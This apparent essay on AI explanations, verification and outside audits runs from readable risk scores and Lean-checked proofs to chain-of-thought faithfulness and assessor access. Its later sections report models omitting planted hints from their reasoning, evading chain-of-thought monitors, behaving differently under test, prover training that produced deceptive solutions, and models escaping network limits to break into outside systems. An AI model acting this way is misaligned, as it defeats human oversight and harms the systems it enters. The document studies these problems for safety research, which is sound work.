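The usual reply is that a good test record applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong on 1% of images from an old type of scanner and on 40% of images from a new type. If only 1% of the test images come from the new type, the measured error rate is

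0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 1.4%

In a hospital where the new type takes 30% of the images, it would be

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 40% = 12.7%

If the testers recorded which scanner took each image, they could calculate the 12.7% in advance without an explanation of how the model works. But if the test contained no images from the new scanner, the error rate on those images could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the hospital's overall rate anything from 0.7% to 30.7%. More images from the old scanner wouldn't narrow that range. An explanation might narrow it, for instance by showing that the model relies only on features that both scanners record in the same way. But the explanation would have to be accurate, which is itself hard to establish.

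The calculation also assumes that each group's error rate stays the same once people use the system. The asthma rule breaks this assumption, because acting on the prediction changes the patients' treatment. IEEE gives an example from policing. If software predicts crime in a neighbourhood and the police send more officers there, they are likely to find more crime, and the prediction will look more accurate than it was.

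A drug trial measures what happens when doctors give the drug, but developers often test a diagnostic model by comparing its predictions with old records, which show what happened when nobody was using it. A trial in which some hospitals followed the pneumonia model and others didn't could have shown that it endangered asthmatic patients, though perhaps only after some of them had died. Reading the model's rule revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk. Anyone who takes the comparison with medicines seriously should therefore ask for trials of AI systems in use, because a high score on past cases is much weaker evidence.

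The two sides are closer than they first appear. London would restrict a system to the tasks for which studies have shown it to be reliable, and Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel leave open how far anyone can validate a system whose conditions keep changing. Delseny and colleagues, who think explanations are important, would also limit a model's use when its operating conditions are not fully known. The two sides disagree about how often people can specify the conditions of use completely and test a fair sample of each.

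Testers can sometimes come close to showing that a sample represents everything a system will meet. Delseny and colleagues give the example of nearly 90,000 mammograms. All show the same part of the body, taken with calibrated equipment, and the main sources of variation, such as age and genetics, are known, so testers can check that each group is properly represented. For a camera on a moving car, they consider it uncertain or even impossible to show that a sample of images represents everything the car will meet. Engineers can sometimes detect that a new image is unlike the training data, but they can't guarantee beforehand that the data includes everything important.

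The X-ray study suggests caution even about the easier cases. Chest X-rays also show one part of the body under fairly standard conditions, and a sensible list of conditions to vary might have included age, sex and severity of disease. Before 2018, probably few people would have added the metal marker. A list can look complete and still omit the condition the model depends on. This seems the best reason to want explanations even for a system that has passed thorough tests, though testing at several unrelated hospitals would catch many of the same faults.

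### Mathematics that a computer has checked

Formal proof should be the strongest case for accepting a correct result without reasons. A proof covers every case to which the theorem applies, which removes the difficulty about new conditions, and nobody has to understand the proof once a checker has accepted it. However, people still have to read the statement of the theorem.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A mathematician who knows Lean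 could spot the error by reading the statement.

Longer statements are harder to read. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena wrote in a post of not having met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in a definition could easily have made the theorem false.

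As with program specifications, that evidence helps against a statement that is too strong but not against one that is too weak. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. In one paper, OpenAI claims to have proved an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from that paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

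The same month, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had relied on it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the proof written in ordinary mathematical language.

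In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained why this work was necessary. A computer can check whether the formal proof is valid, so for them the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first it wasn't quite, because the formal theorem that OpenAI offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, proving that an animal has hooves and a mane doesn't show that it is a horse, because zebras have both. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

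A second proof checker would have accepted the weaker theorem too. It took people who knew the physics to find the gap.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research that the construction is based on. This does not affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters to the researchers concerned and to anyone who wants to know how much of the result is new.

For the first two weeks, other mathematicians couldn't check any of this because the committee was withholding the material. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee put the Lean proof online on 10 November with part of the material still missing. The committee defended the delay by arguing that a short, fixed wait lets reviewers publish a result together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish.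 But it accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. On 25 November it released everything else it held, marked as unassessed, along with the problems it already knew of.

The committee also plans meetings to help other researchers understand the work. A physicist who accepts that the theorem is true may still want to know why it is true, for example to see whether the method could solve a related problem.

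## When an explanation can itself be checked

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income is too low. She usually cannot tell whether that is the real reason. An explanation is evidence only if it is faithful, meaning it matches what caused the decision, or if it lets the reader confirm the answer directly.

An explanation can prove that an answer is correct without showing how the program found it, or the other way around. The certificate for the greatest common divisor, for example, proves the answer but doesn't show the steps that led to it. A model that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend might list exactly which facts raised its estimate, but the list doesn't show that the prediction will come true.

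### Models simple enough to read

Some models are so simple that they need no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use such models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One of her examples is a score for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A learning algorithm chose the items and the points:

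- up to two points for the number of prior arrests
- one point for prior arrests under local ordinances
- one point for release between the ages of 18 and 24
- minus one point for release at 40 or older

A second table turns the total into a risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, which means a risk of 50.0%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores −1, or 11.9%. The percentages fit the formula

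risk = 1/(1 + e^(1 − score))

which for the 45-year-old gives 1/(1 + e²) = 1/8.39, or 11.9%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, about 2.7.

Anyone can test whether this explanation is faithful by adding up the points and comparing the total with the score the court received. The 20-year-old can see that his age accounts for the whole difference, and his lawyer can argue that this is unfair. The judge can see that the score ignores how serious the current charge is. But the points explain only how the model works, not why younger people are arrested more often, and only data on later arrests can show whether 50% is accurate.

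Many US courts use COMPAS, a secret commercial score that needs more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin reports that, on data from one Florida county, COMPAS is no more accurate than three rules based on age, sex and prior offences. If clerks mistype 1% of the facts, the chance of at least one error on a COMPAS form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The three rules need only three facts, so the chance is about 3%. Judging from its documentation, she also thinks people could understand COMPAS if its owner published it, which would mean that it is a black box only because it is a trade secret.

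### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure, she finds little difference between simple and complex methods. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

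Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) support her view in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They compared seven kinds of additive model, the type Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. Across 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

The newest large comparison points the other way. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report from November, gives results for 99 methods on 51 datasets. Some of them are below, using the best version of each method:

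| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | Average gap to the best error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained neural network) | no | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (many decision trees) | no | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM (additive curves) | yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | no | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | yes | 988 | 33.8% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains the two measures. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1 that a method does better on a given dataset. Kumo-Tabular's 703-point lead over EBM therefore means odds of 10^(703/400), or about 57 to 1. Elo ratings don't measure the size of each win, so the last column matters more. It shows how much lower the best method's error is, on average. If EBM's error on a dataset were 10%, a gap of 20.6% would put the best method's error at about 7.9%.

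Much of the disagreement depends on what people compare the readable models with. EBM still beats the random forest and isn't far behind LightGBM, but it trails networks pretrained on many other tables by a wide margin. Those networks did not exist in this form when Rudin wrote. In *TabArena* (2025), which introduced this comparison, the top method led EBM by only 277 points, so the average performance gap between readable models and the best methods has grown quickly. But the comparison leaves out Rudin's point about the electrical grid, because every method gets the same fixed data and nobody can use a readable model to correct that data.

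The performance lost by using a readable model also varies greatly between problems. In *XNNTab* (2025), where a perfect score is 1, logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset, against 0.716 for XGBoost, a strong black-box method. On another it scored 0.358 against 0.974. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so most of the loss came from choosing the wrong readable model. Choosing the right one in advance is hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that, for sorting cases into classes, the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which method would do best.

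Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces a black box for an important decision should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems sensible whether or not readable models are less accurate on average, because a court or hospital needs to know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using one for its own problem. Her stronger proposal is to ban black boxes for certain decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well.

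Another option is to use a black box to help build a readable model. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) start with a linear formula that approximates the black box's predictions across all cases. For each new case, the black box selects similar past cases, and a second linear formula corrects the first one's errors on those cases. The two formulas together make the prediction, so each feature's contribution is exact. Across 386 evaluations, this method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the black box alone.

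The method's explanations are faithful only about the last step. A loan applicant could learn exactly how many points her income took off her score, but not why the black box compared her with particular people. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions leave out the reason for that comparison.

### Explanations fitted to a black box

When the model is too complicated to read, or its owner wants to keep it secret, a second program can produce an explanation after the decision. The explanation is usually one of two kinds. A feature attribution assigns each fact about the person a share of the responsibility for the decision, for example by changing the facts slightly and measuring how the output changes, or by comparing the person with a reference group. A counterfactual is a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income €10,000 higher.

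The simplest test of faithfulness is to count how often a simplified copy of the model gives the same output as the original. Rudin points out that a copy that agrees 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one decision in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the copy reaches its outputs the same way as the original. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A copy that uses race could match most of the model's predictions, but it would wrongly attribute them to race, which wasn't one of the model's inputs.

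A better test is to change the fact given in the explanation and see whether the output changes. This can expose an explanation unrelated to the model, but an explanation can pass and still leave out most of what matters. Rudin shows two heat maps of the parts of a photograph that an image classifier relied on. One marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute, but they look almost the same.

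A deeper problem is that many different explanations fit the same decision, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) describe in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. For example, suppose a bank approves a loan if income minus debt is at least €20,000. An applicant with €30,000 in income and €15,000 in debt is €5,000 short. She would have got the loan with €5,000 more income, €5,000 less debt, or any combination of the two that adds up to €5,000.

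Attributions have the same ambiguity. The applicant is €10,000 worse off than a typical person who earns €30,000 and owes €5,000, entirely because of her debt. She is also €10,000 worse off than someone who earns €40,000 and owes €15,000, but in that case the whole difference comes from her income. Both calculations are correct, and the bank's rule doesn't determine which reference person to use.

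Real models have more facts and more complicated rules, which makes the ambiguity worse. Bordt and colleagues found the following on standard research datasets:

- Four explanation methods gave clearly different attributions for the same person and the same model.
- On a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals.
- Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions for a diabetes dataset, but the explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same.
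- On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Whether this matters depends on who chooses the explanation. An engineer looking for a fault can try several methods and learn something from each. A bank that expects a rejected customer to sue has reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest, and it can do so without saying anything false. A court would struggle to show that the bank chose wrongly. The bank could use cryptography to prove that it applied a particular explanation method to its secret model, but not that it should have chosen that method.

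Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decisions, but not every explanation is therefore arbitrary. Anyone who can submit a second application with only the income changed can check the claim "You would have got the loan with €5,000 more income." The applicant usually can't do this, but an examiner with black-box access can. Bordt and colleagues advise such an examiner to ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by checking whether the system treats comparable groups differently. They don't claim that such tests can settle every legal question.

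Their criticism applies less to readable models, where the points shown are the calculation. But they knew of no research on how well readable models hold up when the owner has something to hide. An owner who may choose among several equally accurate scores has some freedom to pick one that suits them.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before answering. The model produces this passage in the same way as any other text, and the answer may depend on something that isn't in it, even though the passage reads like an explanation.

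To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran this test on two models. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail do not indicate faithfulness.

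*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test in March to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints changed 10,276 answers, or 29% of those given with a hint. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

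How often the reasoning mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Across all models, the reasoning mentioned hints that appealed to consistency in 35.5% of cases, and hints presented as someone's opinion in 53.9%. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A good result on one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning will mention other influences.

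These percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge what counts as a mention. Three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of an opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. So the higher rates in 2026 may reflect a different way of counting as well as better models.

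Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the answers may also omit it simply because they are much shorter than the reasoning. Either way, a company that shows its customers only the answers withholds the more informative part.

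The hint test covers only influences that the researchers planted. Another method is to cut the reasoning short, or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer, it was probably not relying on that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues tried this on earlier Claude models and found that the results varied considerably from task to task.

### What reading the reasoning can still reveal

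A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. A supervisor checking whether a model is cheating on a programming task needs only some sign of the cheating, not a full account of the model's calculations. Researchers call this weaker requirement monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), looking for misbehaviour in the reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at a model's actions and outputs.

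In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that finding, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change affected the result. In the second, they check whether the monitor can identify how the model reached its answer, and in the third, whether it can recognise a property of the output, such as a deliberate flaw. The researchers warn that monitorability may be fragile and could decline as developers change their training methods or build larger models.

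Monitorability has since declined in at least one leading model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. At most output lengths, a monitor that could read the full record did significantly worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

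OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do rather than how it usually behaves. Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. But auditors have to consider the possibility that a model is hiding something, and a clean-looking chain of thought is now weaker evidence that it isn't. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

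### Explanations that let people check the answer

A reader who can confirm the answer doesn't need the explanation to be faithful. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful to someone who has to accept or reject an AI system's advice when they let that person check it. In the paper's example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding the path might take a person several minutes, but following it with a finger takes seconds, and a path that crosses a wall is obviously wrong.

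The drawn path works like the certificates described earlier, except that a person does the checking. A bad path doesn't prove the answer is wrong, because there might still be another way through.

The benefit can be large even when the program is poor. Fok and Weld imagine a program that labels pictures and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations show at once whether it is right. A person who alone would get 80% right can accept the good answers and work out the rest:

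0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Together, the person and the program score 82%, better than either alone. Without a way to check, the person could only guess when to trust the program.

Fok and Weld then looked at 29 results from earlier experiments to see whether people with an AI system and its explanations did better than either the people or the system alone. In 21 cases they did not. In three they did, but they did about as well with only the system's advice and its stated confidence. The remaining five were clear successes, and they were the only ones in which the explanation let people verify the answer.

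Many of the failures involved feature attributions. Suppose a program says that a film review is favourable and highlights the words that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the program, but the review could end by calling the film terrible, so the reader still has to read all of it. But if someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer, however the program found it.

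Faithfulness alone does not seem to have helped much in such experiments. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people made no better decisions with readable models than with explanations fitted afterwards. Rudin's case for readable models also rests on finding faults in the model and contesting its decisions, so these results don't contradict it. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations can help with debugging and audits, and can teach people over time what a system is good at.

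Five successes are a small basis for a general theory, especially since Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the explanations. Tasks like mazes and factual questions may also suit this kind of teamwork for other reasons. But others can test the theory's predictions. If the task is to find the closest of a maze's three exits, Fok and Weld expect that drawing a path to one exit won't help, because the other two might be closer, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three will.

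In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to give explanations of this kind, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a written solution was correct. A stronger model, the prover, wrote solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers repeated this over several rounds so that the verifier kept learning from the mistakes that had fooled it.

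The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although the training had used only the small model as a checker. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check. The model that wrote the checkable solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness.

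People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. The same training that made honest solutions easier to check made the model better at deceiving people, so a reader who doesn't know which role the model is playing can't trust a solution just because it looks clear. A maze path is safer to trust because a reader can see whether it crosses a wall, no matter who drew it.

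## What outside assessors cannot establish when the software is secret

Few of the claims that AI developers make about safety are as easy to check as a path through a maze. Suppose a developer claims the following about a new chatbot:

- It refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent.
- It couldn't give a working explanation even if it tried.
- Its training data did not contain the questions of the medical exam it passed.
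- When the company's own staff use it to write code, a monitoring program reads the logs and alerts a person to anything suspicious.

Which of these an outside assessor can test depends on what the developer lets the assessor see.

### Public documents and black-box queries

Someone who has only the published documents can't test any of the four claims. They can check whether the developer has stated each claim precisely, and whether its figures would support the claim if they were true. Many claims fail even these checks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies' current statements about the risk of losing control of AI are far too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models.

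With black-box access, an assessor can test the first claim by asking for the recipe in as many ways as they can think of. A single working answer refutes it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system and work whatever is inside it. A study of the weights would be wasted if the developer then served customers a different model.

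A thousand refusals are weak evidence that a model can't produce a dangerous recipe, since it may be able to produce the recipe and still refuse. Developers sometimes let assessors query a version without the refusal training, which helps, but the assessors have to trust that the two versions are otherwise the same. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that black-box access prevents assessors from studying the parts of a system separately. Assessors can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model's weights, because the stolen copy would run without the filter.

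The system may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the same problem in AI the "Volkswagen problem". A developer that knows which account belongs to the assessor could make the system do this deliberately. It can also happen unintentionally, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in May 2026 that evaluators need white-box access for this reason.

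### A fault on one input in 2⁶⁴

Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number and works correctly on every input except one. An assessor sends it a billion random queries. The chance of hitting the faulty input is

10⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 10⁹ / (1.84 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1 in 18 billion

By the 3/n rule, a billion queries without a failure still leave room for about 55 billion faulty inputs.

An assessor who can read the code might find the fault in minutes if it is a line that compares the input with a particular number. But a programmer can hide the number by storing only a scrambled version of it, called a cryptographic hash, and comparing that with the hash of the input. The assessor would then see that some input gets special treatment but couldn't work out which.

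In a neural network, a fault may depend on thousands of weights, none of which looks unusual. Tools that search for bad inputs usually follow the slope of the output towards a failure, but a fault that appears on exactly one input may produce no useful slope anywhere else. Inspection can reveal a rare fault, but failing to find one does not show that none exists. Only a proof covering every input can show that, and nobody can yet produce one for large networks.

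### Looking inside the model

Casper and colleagues use the term grey-box access for a level between black-box and white-box access, in which the assessor also sees some internal signals. The most common signal is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model starts to comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries. An assessor who sees only the model's answers has about a 1% chance of observing this in 100 queries, but one who also sees the probabilities would find it on the first query, because the token that begins the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001.

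With white-box access, an assessor can also use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the refusals. They can test the second claim directly by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples often undoes safety training. If the model then produces the recipe, it contained the knowledge all along. If it doesn't, the second claim becomes more believable, though a more skilful assessor might still extract the recipe.

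Internal signals can sometimes support a claim that something is absent, which queries can't do without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. Suppose a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. If no classifier trained on the model's internal activity can recover this, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An assessor can try only some classifiers, so failing to find one that works is strong evidence at best.

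Assessors cannot check the third and fourth claims from the weights alone, because the weights don't include a list of the training data or show whether anyone looks at the monitor's alerts.

### Training data, logs and staff

For those claims the assessor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes training data, code, documentation, internal test results and details of how the company uses the model. An assessor can search the training data for the exam questions, use the logs to plant suspicious behaviour and see whether the monitor catches it, and interview staff to find out what happens next. In March 2026, for example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

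Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine whole training runs, including intermediate versions of the model and the reward signals, because a test of the finished model may come too late to show how it learned to deceive.

Even here, outside assessors must trust that the developer has shown them everything relevant. An honest developer can leave something out by mistake. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that staff noticed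 the omission in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Neither Anthropic nor an outsider reading the July announcement had any way of knowing that the count was incomplete. Anthropic discovered this while preparing records for someone else, before METR had analysed anything.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

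The best public example of what an assessor can and can't establish from a private document is from the same summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from the company's models. One section covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It sets out its argument in numbered claims, much like an assurance case. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

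METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which contains material left out of the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight and say that it rests solely on that document. They could therefore judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but had to take the evidence itself on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking it.

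The outside assessors' best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk was low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

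The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring, even if they reasoned well. The verdict of "low risk" still held only because it didn't depend much on the monitoring. That will change, because each new model is more capable than the last and the argument for low risk will have to rely more on the safeguards.

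### Deeper access, less to publish

METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on matters such as computing power and the use of AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

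METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them. But METR notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders cannot examine it.

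Here too, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of the August report said about the speed-up. The public version reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's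 early-warning threshold.

These two examples come from one company, and we know about them because it gave METR access and let it publish. They show that a public version can mislead without containing an error, but not that companies generally make their public versions more reassuring.

During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 studying how the models had behaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

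METR's report on the incident nevertheless gave readers a good deal of information, though it left out the prompts and the code behind the analysis. Cotra, who was involved, says that if you read it carefully, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". At Anthropic the assessors saw more, but less of what they saw became public. The difference is partly due to the subject, since an account of a break-in helps competitors less than figures on how a company trains its models. But in general, the deeper an assessor looks, the more of what they find is likely to be confidential.

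### Why developers limit access

Developers' worries about access fall into a few kinds, and they don't all justify the same restrictions.

The most serious risk of giving outsiders access is theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards and nobody could take it back. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an outsider with partial access can use token probabilities to work out details such as a model's size. A version without refusals would help a malicious assessor carry out a cyberattack. An assessor who works for several competing companies may also carry ideas between them without meaning to. Logs can contain customers' private documents and conversations, which the developer may have promised not to show anyone.

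Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to selected outsiders and let them report on it.

Assessors can test a model without its weights leaving the developer's computers, by sending in tests and receiving only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access when the assessor can run any test but can't copy the model. They admit that it is hard to build. For example, a developer might withhold the weights but return certain products of weights and internal signals, from which an assessor could reconstruct the weights.

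Assessors can also work on site, in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. On-site assessors may accidentally see more secrets than remote assessors, so Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, supervising their work, limiting what they take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. According to its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename.

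Casper and colleagues also point out that companies already trust their employees with thousands of such secrets and regularly hire researchers away from each other, so an employee who moves to a rival may leak more than an auditor would.

I would separate the reasons by what they protect.

The risk of theft justifies keeping the weights on the developer's own computers, but not refusing to allow tests there. Competition justifies redacting training methods, but hardly withholding the share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor missed. Developers can protect customers' privacy by removing names from logs or using logs from their own staff. These safeguards let more people examine the evidence, but the public still cannot see it and has to trust those who can, unless sealed hardware, cryptographic proofs or a court order can make more of it public.

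### Graded audits

"Independently assessed" can describe anything from a week of queries to months inside the company, so several groups have proposed grades. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that they believe match the code's own wording:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
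|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
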